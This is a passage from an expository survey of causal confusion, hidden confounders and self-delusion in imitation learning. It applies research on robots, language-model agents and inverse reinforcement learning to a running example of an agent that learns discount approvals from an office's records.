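In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) try to find the relevant inputs with fewer trials or questions by varying the situation in which the expert starts. They keep an input only if some feature of the starting situation is statistically linked both to that input and to what the expert then does. They prove that, under their assumptions, this never removes a true cause, and they demonstrate the method on two simple control tasks. An office version might give the director test requests that differ in customer size and other features. The exception code would be blank at the start of every request, so the method would discard it.

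*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) builds a search over subsets into a more recent type of robot model and reports that the model then performs better in new environments. However, the model turns camera images into 153,600 numbers, which is too many to try every subset, according to the paper.

Other researchers get the information from the person giving the demonstration. For *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded people's eye movements during 1,160 minutes of Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving. Training penalizes the policy when the parts of the image that most activate its network differ from those the person looked at. The policy doesn't need an eye tracker once it is trained.

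Across 15 games, the method scored on average 13.0 percent higher than behavioral cloning on normal screens and 27.1 percent higher when the screen showed the previous action. The 179 percent figure in the paper's abstract compares this gain with the gains of competing methods. The method did not always recover all of the score lost when the screen showed the previous action. In the game Qbert, behavioral cloning's score fell from 8,646 on the normal screen to 3,597 with the previous action displayed, and gaze data raised it to 5,840.

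Banayeeanzade and colleagues argue for the method by assuming that the expert does not look at misleading features, which they admit is not always true. They also did not design it for the copycat problem, where the misleading feature is a previous action that the agent works out from several frames. Unlike a symbol on the screen, that action has no location that players can ignore.

Dai and colleagues ask the people training a robot arm to attach small markers to the relevant objects and name them aloud. While the policy learns, the software blanks out the rest of the image. Another network then learns to extract the same features from the full image, so the robot can later work without markers or spoken hints.

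In their user study, ten people taught the arm to place a cup under a coffee machine. They had five minutes with each method and gave about nine demonstrations with markers and speech, or eleven without. The robot succeeded in more than 77 percent of tests with the extra information, compared with about 40 percent for behavioral cloning. Eight of the ten had interacted with robots before, so people without that experience might find the method harder.

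For approvals, the equivalent would be to ask the director which fields she used. She would not name the exception code, since it was blank when she decided. Asking her would not help if the records lacked the fact behind her decision, and an imperfect substitute for that fact can do harm. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), simulated robots that took their heading from a wind-disturbed compass turned into walls when the wind changed.

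### Language-model agents and office work

Robot models built on language models can also do well without the information that should guide them. *LangForce* (2026) describes a model trained on camera images without instructions. It completed 44.6 percent of attempts across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8 percent for a model that also received instructions. The test scenes closely resembled the training scenes, so the image often showed which task to do. A model that ignores its instructions can therefore score almost as well on this benchmark as one that follows them. This does not prove that the model with instructions ignored them.

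Developers of agents that operate websites and other software often use behavioral cloning too, by fine-tuning a language model on recordings of expert sessions. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) cites earlier findings that such agents become unreliable after small changes to the interface. It examines whether standard benchmarks can distinguish agents that have learned what actions mean from those that have learned shortcuts tied to one interface. Such a shortcut would closely resemble causal confusion, because the layout of a page accompanies the expert's choice but isn't the reason for it. But an agent might also fail because it had never encountered the new layout.

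Language-model agents also tend to repeat themselves. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) reports that an agent succeeded less often in conditions where it got stuck more often in loops of repeated actions, with a correlation of −0.69. The agent had fewer loops when noise was added to its observations. These loops resemble the copycat problem, but they may not come from imitating an expert, and the correlation does not establish that they caused the failures.

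None of these three studies isolates causal confusion in a language-model agent, and none uses office records. There is still reason to expect the problem in offices, because staff fill in fields after decisions and an agent handling requests will create some of the entries it later reads. A language model might avoid using the exception code if the field's name or a manual made clear that staff enter it after approval. But fine-tuning on thousands of records in which the code perfectly predicts approval would still strongly reinforce using it.

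## When the deciding fact is not in the record at all

In the discount example, an agent can't exceed 70 percent accuracy whichever recorded fields it uses, because none of them shows the phone call. In such a case, what an agent can still learn by imitation depends mainly on whether the missing fact affects the outcome as well as the decision, and on whether anything the agent observes reveals that fact.

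### When copying the expert's rates is enough

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give the example of drones that film highways. A developer could use the footage to train a policy that sets a car's acceleration from the speeds and positions of that car and the one ahead. But human drivers also react to the tail light of the car ahead, which the drone data do not include.

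```
        tail light (not recorded)
           ↙               ↘
   acceleration   →   quality of driving
```

The recorded speeds and positions affect acceleration and quality too, but the learner can see them. Zhang and colleagues give a test, the π-backdoor criterion, for whether a learner can match the expert's results:

1. Delete every arrow that leaves the action. Here, this removes the arrow from acceleration to quality.
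2. Choose a set of recorded facts for the policy to use, and hold them fixed.
3. Look for a route that still connects the action with the outcome, whichever way its arrows point. Holding a fact fixed closes any route through it. The exception is a fact that both neighbouring arrows on the route point to, which closes the route only while it is left free.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if some set of facts leaves no open route, the learner can match the expert's average results by copying how often the expert took each action given those facts. They also prove that if a route stays open for every set, no policy computed from the records is guaranteed to match the expert. The highway graph fails this test because the route from acceleration through the tail light to quality contains no recorded fact that could close it.

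A constructed driving example, in which every variable is 0 or 1, shows how much a learner can lose. The driving scores 1 when the acceleration differs from a hidden coin flip and 0 otherwise. The driver can work out the coin flip from the tail light and the traffic, so she always scores 1. When a learner acts, it has only the recorded speeds and positions, which contain no information about the coin flip. It therefore averages 0.5 whatever policy it uses, even with unlimited footage.

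The discount example fails in the same way. A promise leads the director to approve, and it also affects the outcome, because a customer who received a promise is more likely to leave after a refusal. If she instead approved requests that reached her before lunch, and the time of day did not otherwise affect the business, the graph would pass. The rate-matching imitator would still agree with her on only 600 of 1,000 requests, but the company would do as well with the imitator as with her. The criterion concerns results, and disagreement on individual cases does not worsen results when the expert's unrecorded reason has no effect on them.

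A missing fact may also matter only in some situations. Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023), in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, describe a driver who follows a speed limit that the training data omit. A learner copies her average speed and may crash on a winding road or hold up traffic on a highway. But in heavy traffic the limit doesn't affect her speed, so the learner can match it. Similarly, if the director refused every discount above 50 percent no matter who phoned, an agent could learn those refusals from the records and pass the other requests to a person.

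Jamshidi and colleagues prove that when such exceptions are taken into account, deciding in general whether imitation is possible is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Without the exceptions, one check of the graph is enough.

### Recorded facts that stand in for a missing one

A learner can do without the missing fact if the record contains enough to infer it. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a human driver who reacts to car horns, when the training data are only visual. Three variables, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, describe the traffic in front, behind and to the side. The horn is 1 when an odd number of these variables are 1, and the driver scores 1 if her action matches the horn.

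A learner with cameras on every side cannot hear the horn but can calculate its value from what the cameras show, so it also scores 1. Without side cameras, the learner has neither the sound nor the view that could replace it. It does not know whether the third variable is 0 or 1, and the right action for one value is wrong for the other, so any policy averages 0.5.

These examples are worst cases because losing one variable leaves the learner with no useful information. In the discount example, customer size still helps predict whether a promise was made, so the majority imitator does better than guessing. A log of which customers each outage affected might help the agent as the side cameras help the car, provided that account managers usually made promises to those customers.

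### When old decisions fit opposite rules

An organisation may base decisions on a fact for years before recording it. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) studies this situation, in which the agent can observe the fact when it acts but the expert's old data lack it.

Suppose the company adds an "outage promise" box to its discount form this year, and the agent has to learn from old decisions how to use it. The old records show 400 approvals in 1,000 requests, but not which customers had a promise. They fit the rule "approve those with a promise" if 400 customers had one, and fit "approve those without a promise" equally well if 600 did. An agent that wrongly picked the second rule would refuse every customer with a promise and approve everyone else.

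Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that two policies can fit expert data equally well even though one is the best possible and the other the worst. This can happen when the missing fact does not change how the situation develops after an action, when it has at least as many possible values as there are actions, and when nobody knows how common each value was in the old data. In these conditions, the data are useless for imitation without further information, and imitating them can produce what the researchers call a catastrophic policy.

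Knowing how common the fact was can remove some of the ambiguity. If the company knows that 400 of the old customers had a promise, the reversed rule would have produced 600 approvals, so the company can rule it out from the records. If exactly half had a promise, both rules would have produced 500 approvals, and the company could not tell from the records which one was used.

The problem also disappears if the missing fact doesn't affect what counts as success. Any policy that reproduces the expert's overall frequencies of situations and actions is then optimal, as long as the old data covered every value of the fact that the agent will encounter.

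The researchers tested imitation in a simulated recommender system with 100 expert runs and 20 user characteristics that were missing from the expert data. When the simulated users had the same mix of characteristics as the users behind the expert data, the imitator scored optimally. Its score fell as the two groups diverged, and when the mix was fully reversed, it learned a catastrophic policy, although its own measure of success suggested an optimal one. The researchers chose these user populations to produce severe shifts and do not claim they are realistic.

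Expert data that lack the deciding fact can still be useful if the agent also receives rewards. One method trains the agent on those rewards, with an extra incentive to resemble the expert, and reweights the expert runs so that their mix of situations is closer to the one the agent now faces. This provably converges to an optimal policy under any shift in the distribution of the missing fact, provided that the expert data covered every value of that fact. The proof does not establish that the expert data make learning faster, but in simulations of robots that feed, dress, bathe and give drinks to patients, adding the data led to better policies than training on rewards alone.

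In the company's case, complaints after refusals would soon show which of the two rules was right. The agent can use this feedback because it can see the box. If it saw only customer size, it could learn from feedback which sizes to approve but could not get past the 70 percent ceiling.

### What a long history can reveal

An agent that never observes the missing fact may be able to infer it over time. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies hidden facts that stay fixed throughout a task. Its simplest example is a bandit, a game like a slot machine, with five arms, one of which is correct. The expert knows which one, but the learner receives only a noisy signal after each pull. The learner can find the correct arm by pulling every arm often enough.

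The researchers prove that a learner can eventually match the expert's average results if the history reveals the hidden fact, early mistakes are recoverable, and training includes the learner's own attempts. Training can include these attempts by asking an expert about them, as DAgger does, or by letting the learner practise in the environment and comparing its behaviour with the expert's.

Behavioral cloning on recorded demonstrations has no such guarantee. The bound on its average gap adds up all the errors from the beginning, while the bound for methods that train on the learner's attempts depends on the errors that remain after a long time. The researchers prove that in some tasks, early errors do widen cloning's gap by as much as its bound allows.

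In the bandit game, cloning matched the expert at some noise levels and failed completely at others, with a sharp boundary between them. Where it failed, the imitator chose its first arm at random and then kept pulling it, so it was right in about one game in five even after 2,000 pulls. Swamy and colleagues call this latching. Cloning worked across a wider range of noise levels when the expert made more mistakes, because the expert's behaviour was then closer to the imitator's initial random choices.

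More history can make a cloned policy worse. In one simulated task, a robot had to run at a target speed. The expert knew that speed, but the learner could observe only whether the robot was too fast or too slow. Giving the cloned policy the last five time steps lowered its reward. With the same history, DAgger's reward did not drop sharply, and its predictions of the expert's actions eventually improved.

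Swamy and colleagues treat latching as the same effect as the copycat problem described earlier. They think it is hard to give strong guarantees for remedies that use only recorded data, including Wen and colleagues' method, which removes information about the previous action.

### Why an agent's own decision is not evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains latching with an example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens that box, so someone who watches her open box 1 can correctly infer that the prize is there. An imitator that does not know has to choose at random. If it then treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as it would the expert's, it becomes certain that it chose the right box, whichever one it opened.

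In *self-delusion*, the imitator treats its own action as evidence about a fact that only the expert knew. The action should count as an intervention, because the prize's location did not influence it. Let θ be the location and a the action. For the expert, P(θ | a) equals 1 when θ is the box she opened. For the imitator, P(θ | do(a)) stays at one half after the choice.

The same calculation applies to a large customer who asks for a discount. Before any decision, the probability of a promise is 0.6. The director approves every request with a promise and no others, so 60 percent of large requests end in approval. By Bayes' rule,

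P(promise | approve) = P(approve | promise) × P(promise) / P(approve) = 1 × 0.6 / 0.6 = 1.

An agent that sees only the customer's size approves without knowing whether there was a promise. Its approval does not change the probability of a promise, so P(promise | do(approve)) = 0.6. The table gives the probability of a promise at each point.

| | Large customer | Small customer |
|---|---|---|
| Before a decision | 0.6 | 0.2 |
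| After the director approves | 1 | 1 |
| After the director refuses | 0 | 0 |
| After the agent approves or refuses | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The agent can go wrong without an explicit belief about promises. Suppose that after each of the director's approvals, the account manager wrote to confirm that the promised price would also apply next year. An agent that learned this pattern from the records and approves all 500 large customers will send 500 letters. Of these customers, 200 were never promised a price, and the company will owe them a second year of discounts. The prediction that a letter follows an approval was correct as long as the director did the approving.

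Self-delusion can also make an agent misread feedback. In Ortega and colleagues' version of the bandit game, the expert chooses the best of five arms with a probability of 0.6 and each of the others with 0.1. The best arm pays with a probability of 0.75, and the others with 0.25. Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3 at random and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as its own, its belief that arm 3 is best should fall from 0.2 to

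0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) ≈ 0.08.

If it treats the pull as the expert's, it also counts the probability that the expert would have made that choice, and its belief rises:

(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) ≈ 0.33.

A failed attempt has made the imitator more confident in the arm that failed. In one sample run from Ortega and colleagues, an imitator that reasoned this way pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although that arm gave a reward only five times and another arm was best. In the three runs where the imitator treated its pulls as interventions, it tried several arms and then mostly chose the best one.

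Kumor and colleagues found a related difficulty in tasks with two decisions. In their example, the expert's first action copies a hidden coin flip. Before the second decision, a recorded signal shows whether that coin matches a second hidden coin. In the expert's records, the first action and the signal together reveal the second coin. The imitator cannot see the first coin, so its first action does not help reveal the second, and it scores 0.5 where the expert scores 1. Both decisions nevertheless pass a standard causal test. The researchers therefore developed a stricter test that replaces the expert's later actions with the imitator's before it checks the earlier ones.

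### How self-delusion differs from ordinary confounding

Ortega and colleagues state in a footnote that self-delusion is unrelated to the problem of observational confounding. An analyst can make the ordinary confounding error without taking any action, for example by blaming discounts for customer losses that outages caused.

In self-delusion, the model may predict everything in the old records correctly. The error begins when the agent uses those predictions to choose an action and then interprets that action as if the expert had chosen it. Calling the two errors "unrelated" is rather strong, since both require a hidden common cause, but they need different corrections. An agent can avoid self-delusion by treating its own decisions as interventions, while the analyst made no decisions and has to account for the outages.

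A developer can fix causal confusion, discussed in the previous section, by choosing the right inputs. But Ortega and colleagues point out that self-delusion persists no matter how much data the developer collects or how powerful the model is, because the demonstrations still depend on a fact the agent lacks.

### Learning from consequences

The agent can still learn from what happens after it acts. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 90 percent of customers with a promise complain when the company refuses them, compared with 10 percent of those without one. The agent refuses a large customer, who then complains. Starting from 0.6, the probability of a promise becomes

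(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.93.

If the customer doesn't complain, the probability falls to 0.14. An agent that treated its own refusal as the director's would have set the probability to 0 before the customer replied, and no complaint could then raise it. Even an agent that reasons correctly learns about the promise only after the refusal, so correct reasoning helps mainly with customers who come back.

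To train an agent to reason in this way, Ortega and colleagues propose *counterfactual teaching*. The agent predicts what the expert would do and then acts. The expert, who can see the hidden fact, reveals the action she would have taken, and training penalises the agent for giving that action a low probability. The next step continues from what the agent did, so the agent learns from histories that contain its own actions alongside correct advice. Although this training resembles DAgger, researchers designed DAgger to help imitators that drift into situations the expert never demonstrated.

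The company would have to ask the director about requests that the agent was already handling, and she would need to know about the phone calls. This method fails when only old records exist. If the agent approves a request that the director refused, the record does not show how the customer would have reacted to an approval. A similar record that begins with an approval cannot supply the answer, because the hidden fact may have been different in that case. Ortega and colleagues called this an open problem in 2021 and concluded that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions."

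Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, replace the expert's advice with practice in the environment. In their example, human drivers slow down because they have heard a forecast of ice. A self-driving car that imitates them has no forecast, and may conclude from its own high speed that there is no ice. Their method makes it infer ice only from how the road responds:

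1. The imitator acts in the environment and records what happens. It does not know the hidden fact, so its actions carry no direct information about it.
2. An inference model learns to estimate the hidden fact from the environment's responses to those actions.
3. The researchers apply this model to the expert's recorded runs. The imitator then learns to predict the expert's action from the situation and the estimated fact.
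4. In use, the imitator updates its estimate after each response and acts on the new one.

In the bandit game, the resulting policy came very close to one that treats past actions as interventions, while ordinary cloning reproduced the deluded policy. The researchers also tested their method on three simulated control tasks, in which the expert knew which of a spacecraft's controls had been swapped, the target speed of a running robot, or the place another robot had to reach. The method clearly outperformed ordinary cloning in all three. It matched DAgger in two and came close in the third, without asking the expert anything during training.

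Vuorio and colleagues also prove that recorded demonstrations alone can be enough in principle. The proof requires infinitely many demonstrations of infinite length, in each of which the demonstrator tries every action in every situation infinitely often. Office records are far more limited. The director never refuses a customer who has a promise, so her records cannot show how such a customer would react to a refusal.

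The practical version has its own limitations. The agent has to practise, which is harmless in a simulator but would mean refusing real customers to see who complains. The method also assumes that the hidden fact stays the same throughout a task, which fails in the researchers' example of a road where conditions change from one stretch to the next. It can only discover facts that affect how the environment responds, so if customers accepted every refusal without complaining, the agent could not learn who had a promise.

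### Causes that the expert cannot see either

The methods so far assume that the expert knew the hidden fact, but some unrecorded influences are hidden from her too. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) covers both kinds of influence in one framework and proposes a way to learn from a fixed set of records.

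Airline ticket pricing is an example. Staff set a profit margin using knowledge of seasons and events that the data do not include. Operating costs, which fluctuate and which the staff do not know when they set the margin, then change the actual price. A learner should try to infer what the staff knew about demand, but it should not copy the effect of the costs as if the staff had intended it.

The framework writes the recorded action at time t as

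aₜ = π_E(sₜ, uₜᵒ) + uₜᵋ.

Here sₜ is the recorded situation, uₜᵒ is what only the expert saw, and π_E is her policy. The noise uₜᵋ, which she did not see, averages zero. It can also affect the recorded situations, so a policy trained on recent history will learn to predict some of the noise along with her intentions.

To remove the noise, Shao and colleagues assume it is unrelated to noise from k or more steps earlier. The history up to k steps ago can then serve as an *instrument*, a variable that helps predict the current situation but is unrelated to the current noise. They look for a policy whose actions equal the recorded ones on average across cases with the same early history, because the noise cancels out in this average.

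They also prove a limit on how much worse the imitator can do than the expert over T steps:

expert's total reward − imitator's total reward ≤ T²(cεν + 2δ).

Here ε is the error that remains after training. The factor ν is larger when the early history is a weaker instrument, and c reflects how sensitive the noise distribution is to small changes in the action. δ is an upper limit on how far the information in the history falls short of what the expert knew. Better training can reduce ε, but the part that contains δ remains even if ε falls to zero.

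The factor T² makes the limit loose for long tasks. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the gap cannot exceed T. With 100 steps and δ = 0.01, the second term alone gives 100² × 0.02 = 200, twice the largest possible gap. The formula is more useful for showing what the loss depends on than for certifying that a particular agent is safe.

In a simulation of the airline example, each method learned from 40 recorded runs of 500 steps. Ordinary cloning scored close to a random policy, with or without history. A method that removed the noise but ignored the staff's private knowledge did better, and the new method came closest to the expert. The new method did best when the noise lasted only one step. When the noise lasted 20 steps, its advantage over the method that ignored private knowledge almost disappeared, because a history that ended 20 steps earlier revealed little about current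 demand. The methods ranked similarly in three simulated robot tasks.

Users of the method must know k or an upper limit on it, which they generally cannot verify from data. The method also assumes that the noise is added to the action. The researchers warn that this assumption often fails in healthcare. It suits choosing the size of a discount better than deciding whether to approve one.

Self-delusion may remain a problem too. The learned policy infers the expert's private knowledge from a history that includes her past actions, and δ describes how well this works in runs she controlled. Once the agent acts, the history contains its own actions instead, and by Ortega and colleagues' argument these do not carry the same information.

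### Agents that learn from their own output

A company can build self-delusion into its records by storing an agent's decisions alongside the director's. Suppose the majority imitator handles 1,000 new requests with the same mix of sizes, approving all 500 from large customers and refusing all 500 from small ones. The company then trains a new model on both years of records, in which the approval rate has risen from 60 to 80 percent for large customers and fallen from 20 to 10 percent for small ones. After another year of the same decisions, the rates are 87 and 7 percent. Customer size increasingly looks like the reason for approval, although the director never used it.

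Ortega and colleagues warn of this for language models, whose output may end up in the web text that developers later use for training. It can also happen within a single conversation, because a language model reads the text so far, including its own words, before it adds the next one. Words that a person wrote are evidence of what that person knew or intended, but the model's own words are not. Unless training teaches the model this difference, it can treat something it just made up as established. Their paper opens with an imagined conversation in which a restaurant's AI claims that cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a correction that the menu is tacos, and then returns to cheeseburgers.

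Training on staff's written answers could encourage such inventions even before the model reads its own output. Suppose the director's staff wrote "as we agreed after the outage" to all 300 large customers with a promise and to none of the other 200. A model that is given only the customer's size, and not whether there was a promise, will reproduce this pattern by including the phrase in 60 percent of its letters to large customers. On average, 120 of those 300 letters will refer to an agreement that never existed. The rest of each letter may then build on that agreement, for example by offering to extend it.

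The calculation shows what accurate imitation would produce in this case, but not how often deployed language models invent such facts. Ortega and colleagues support their point about language models with theory and the imagined conversation, not with measurements of a trained model. They expect the effect to be small when the text people supply reveals most of what the writers knew. In a ticket system, that would depend on whether the text the model reads mentions the phone call.

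## What language models infer about why people decided as they did

A company that knows its records lack reasons may ask a language model to read a ticket or an approval and write a sentence explaining why someone acted as they did. Developers can train agents on these explanations, and managers can turn them into rules for new cases. How reliable the explanations are depends on how much a decision reveals about the reason for it.

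### Why behaviour does not settle the reason

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a family of methods that infer what people want from what they do. These methods produce a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation higher the more the person wants it. Inferring the person's goal, rather than copying their actions as behavioral cloning does, lets an agent pursue that goal in situations the person never faced.

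Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone is not enough to determine a person's goal. They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into actions and contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. The person's policy is then π = p(R). An observer sees only π and has to infer both p and R from it. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because one can always choose a planner that produces π whatever R is.

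Suppose an observer even knows about the phone calls in the discount example, and so knows the director's rule exactly. Several explanations still fit.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| The company to keep its promises | She picks the action that serves this wish |
| Nothing in particular | She follows the rule out of habit |
| To approve exactly the requests she approves | She picks the action that serves this wish |
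| The company to break its promises | She always picks the action that serves this wish least |

All four predict the same 1,000 decisions. Watching her longer would not help, because the observer already knows what she would do in every case.

Choosing the simplest explanation may not identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. A few lines of code can turn any policy into the second or third explanation in the table, so these are about as short as an explanation can be. The fourth adds only two minus signs to the first. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account of a person is longer than the empty ones, because it has to state how strongly each bias affects each decision.

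The result depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the right explanation is the shortest. People often agree when they judge each other's motives, which Armstrong and Mindermann attribute to shared assumptions about what others want and how sensibly they pursue it. They argue that people cannot get these assumptions from observation. A language model probably picks up many of them from human writing, so it is unlikely to suggest that the director wants to break promises. But it cannot work out from what people usually want whether an account manager phoned about this customer.

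### What an observer who knows less will conclude

In practice the observer does not know about the calls. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans discuss what happens when inverse reinforcement learning starts from a wrong model of the person. Someone who knows more than the observer assumes can look irrational while acting sensibly. An observer can also overestimate what someone knows. If a person walks to a café without knowing it has closed, an observer who assumes they knew will conclude that they wanted a walk.

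A common method assumes that people choose well apart from random mistakes, and make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. For a yes-or-no decision, the probability of approval is

P(approve) = e^V / (e^V + 1),

where V is how much more the person values approving than refusing. Applied to the director's records, with customer size as the only input, this gives

V = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41 for large customers, and

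V = ln(0.2 / 0.8) ≈ −1.39 for small ones.

According to this method, the director mildly favours discounts for large customers and dislikes them for small ones, so her 200 refusals of large customers and 100 approvals of small ones were mistakes. In fact she made no mistakes and did not care about size. An agent built to pursue the inferred preference without the supposed mistakes will make the same decisions as the majority imitator, and the company will also have a false theory of what its director wants.

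More data can strengthen such an error. Steinhardt and Evans simulate an observer watching Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a model that treats her as rational apart from random noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. A model that allows for procrastination never assigns this a high probability.

A false reason can also predict a person's actions well. In another of their examples, someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that models the person as enjoying boring tasks predicts 99 percent of the actions correctly. A system that models the goal could get all of them right, but small errors in that model could push it below 99 percent. Steinhardt and Evans accept that a correct model might allow finer predictions, such as exactly how the person works,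 but they note that simple statistics of word sequences once predicted text better than models built on grammar, although linguists had good reasons to expect the opposite.

They also point out that online data has systematic gaps. A web service may record a student reading course notes every day but have no record of the exam the student was preparing for. Similarly, approval software may record the director opening a request but not the call she took beforehand.

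### Reasons written after the action

Some developers add reasons to recorded work because agents learn better with them. In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe doing this for agents that operate a desktop computer. They collected 22,625 tasks that people had performed on their own computers. Their software recorded the screen, mouse and keyboard input, and a structured description of what was on the screen, then reduced each recording to screenshots, each paired with an action.

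The researchers paired each action with a screenshot from before the mouse began to move, because a pointer already over a button would make the click trivial to predict. Yet an agent trained on these pairs alone completed only 4.4 percent of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark for desktop work.

They then had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write the reasoning behind each action. It worked in three roles:

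1. As generator, it received the goal, the earlier actions, the screenshots and the code of the action the person took, with a red marker where the person clicked. It described the screen, wrote a line of thought leading to the action, and summarised the action.
2. As reflector, it compared the screen before and after the action and checked whether the action and the reasoning fitted. If it judged a step wrong or redundant, it explained why, and training ignored that step.
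3. As summariser, it rewrote vague goals more precisely and scored the whole demonstration.

Every line of thought produced this way is a rationale that a model, not the person at the computer, wrote after it was given the action. The training data puts the rationale before the action, so the agent learns to write a reason first and then act.

The method improves performance. An agent trained on 27,000 demonstrations, with the added reasoning and other training changes, completed 18.5 percent of the OSWorld tasks. The largest agent, which had more data, reached 45.0 percent on a corrected version of the benchmark. Wang and colleagues attribute an important part of the gains to the reflector.

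These scores do not establish that the written reasons are the ones people had, although the two probably differ little for most of these tasks. In one example, someone has to insert a five-row, two-column table into a slide, and the goal and the screen are enough to explain nearly every click. For an approval, however, the screen may not show the deciding reason.

Suppose the company recorded the director's screen and used the same method. The recording would show a request from a large customer and a click on "Approve". The generator might write that this is a major account and that a discount will protect the relationship. The reflector would confirm that the click hit the right button and that the request was now approved. For one of the 100 small customers she approved, the generator would have to give a different reason, perhaps the customer's potential for growth. Neither rationale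 would mention a promise, because the call never appeared on the screen.

Stricter checking could make this worse. Suppose a reviewing model removed the 200 refusals of large customers and the 100 approvals of small ones as errors. Customer size would then predict every decision in the remaining 700 records. The 300 discarded cases were the only evidence in the data that the director was using something other than size. Wang and colleagues did not observe this problem, because their reflector checks how people operate software and not their business judgement, but it is a danger of extending the method to office decisions.

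Agents trained this way also write reasons while they work, and can be confidently wrong. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent has to install a browser extension stored on the desktop. It clicks "Sign In" after writing that signing in is necessary, and two steps later it writes that signing in wasn't necessary. The next screens helped the agent correct itself. If it gave a false reason for a discount, there might be nothing on the screen to contradict it, and the agent could then treat the reason as a fact, which is the self-delusion described in the previous section.

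### Finding a reason that someone gave on a call

Sometimes a company records the spoken reason for a decision, but in a different system from the decision itself. In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) test whether agents can find the reason, using a benchmark that their employer, Eon, developed. Their software generates a fictional firm and simulates its business systems, including Salesforce for sales, Zendesk for support tickets and Gong for recorded calls. The firm in the experiment has 250 customers, 2,500 deals, 3,000 tickets and 3,506 calls.

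One question concerns a customer that decided against an additional purchase. In the sales system, the salesperson picked "Timing revisit next year" from a fixed list of reasons, so an agent that reads only that system will give timing as the cause. On a recorded call, however, someone at the customer said its board had cancelled the purchase because of an outage, and identified the outage by the customer's last urgent ticket before the deal closed. The agent has to name the cause, find the ticket, and calculate how the lost deal's value compares with the renewed contract's.

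Another question closely resembles the director's phone call. It concerns the service credit, a discount for poor service, that the company owes a customer called Dovewood Analytics. The contract record lists the credit as zero, but on a call, the salesperson promised five percentage points for every month of the contract in which the customer opened an urgent ticket, up to 15. The customer opened urgent tickets in four months, which would give 20 points, so the maximum applies. The correct answer is therefore a 15 percent credit for the ten months from December 2023, the first of those four months, to September 2024, when the contract ends.

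Four of the eight questions depend on a remark in a recorded call. Three require the agent to work out which of several similar records the company relies on, and one requires it to infer a method of calculation from an old report. Gruenbaum and colleagues tested six language models, each in two agent programs, only one of which could run code. Each of the 12 agents answered every question three times, for 24 runs. A run counted as correct only if every value in the answer was right.

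| Model | Correct, no code | Abstained, no code | Correct, with code | Abstained, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 18 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13 | 5 | 12 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 3 |

The best agent answered correctly in 18 of its 24 runs. With so few runs, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 88 percent.

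On the four questions about a remark, the agents were right in 54 of 144 runs. They did best on which contact had left a customer, with 21 of 36 runs correct. They answered the outage question correctly in 13 of 36 runs and the service credit question in 10. Results differed widely between models. The four agents that used Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra were right in 39 of their 48 runs, and the other eight in 15 of 96. Gruenbaum and colleagues conclude that every agent found the rule stated on a call at least some of the time, but the agents that used GPT-5.6 Luna or DeepSeek-V3.2 never got a whole answer right on these questions.

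The two hardest questions involved no spoken remark. One asked which engineer had the most open tasks on the product roadmap, when the firm had both an abandoned roadmap project and a current one. The other asked which of several renewal offers a customer had signed, and the only clue was that one offer's price was still valid on the day of signing. Across both questions, the agents were right in 1 of 72 runs. The paper's abstract gives the total as 84, but its results give 72, which matches 12 agents answering two questions three times each.

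The four strongest agents made fewer requests to the firm's systems on these two questions than on any of the others, averaging between 7 and 17 per run, and they never abstained. This is consistent with Gruenbaum and colleagues' suggestion that the agents open the obvious record, find a plausible value and stop, but the researchers can't confirm it because they did not keep the answers.

Running code made little difference on the eight new questions. Over repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra was right 12 times with code and 13 times without it. Code had helped far more on the 27 ordinary questions, where the question or a company document stated every rule the agent needed. GPT-6 Astra got 24 of those right with code and 8 without it. A program can read thousands of records quickly, but someone has to suspect that the sales system is wrong before writing a program to check it.

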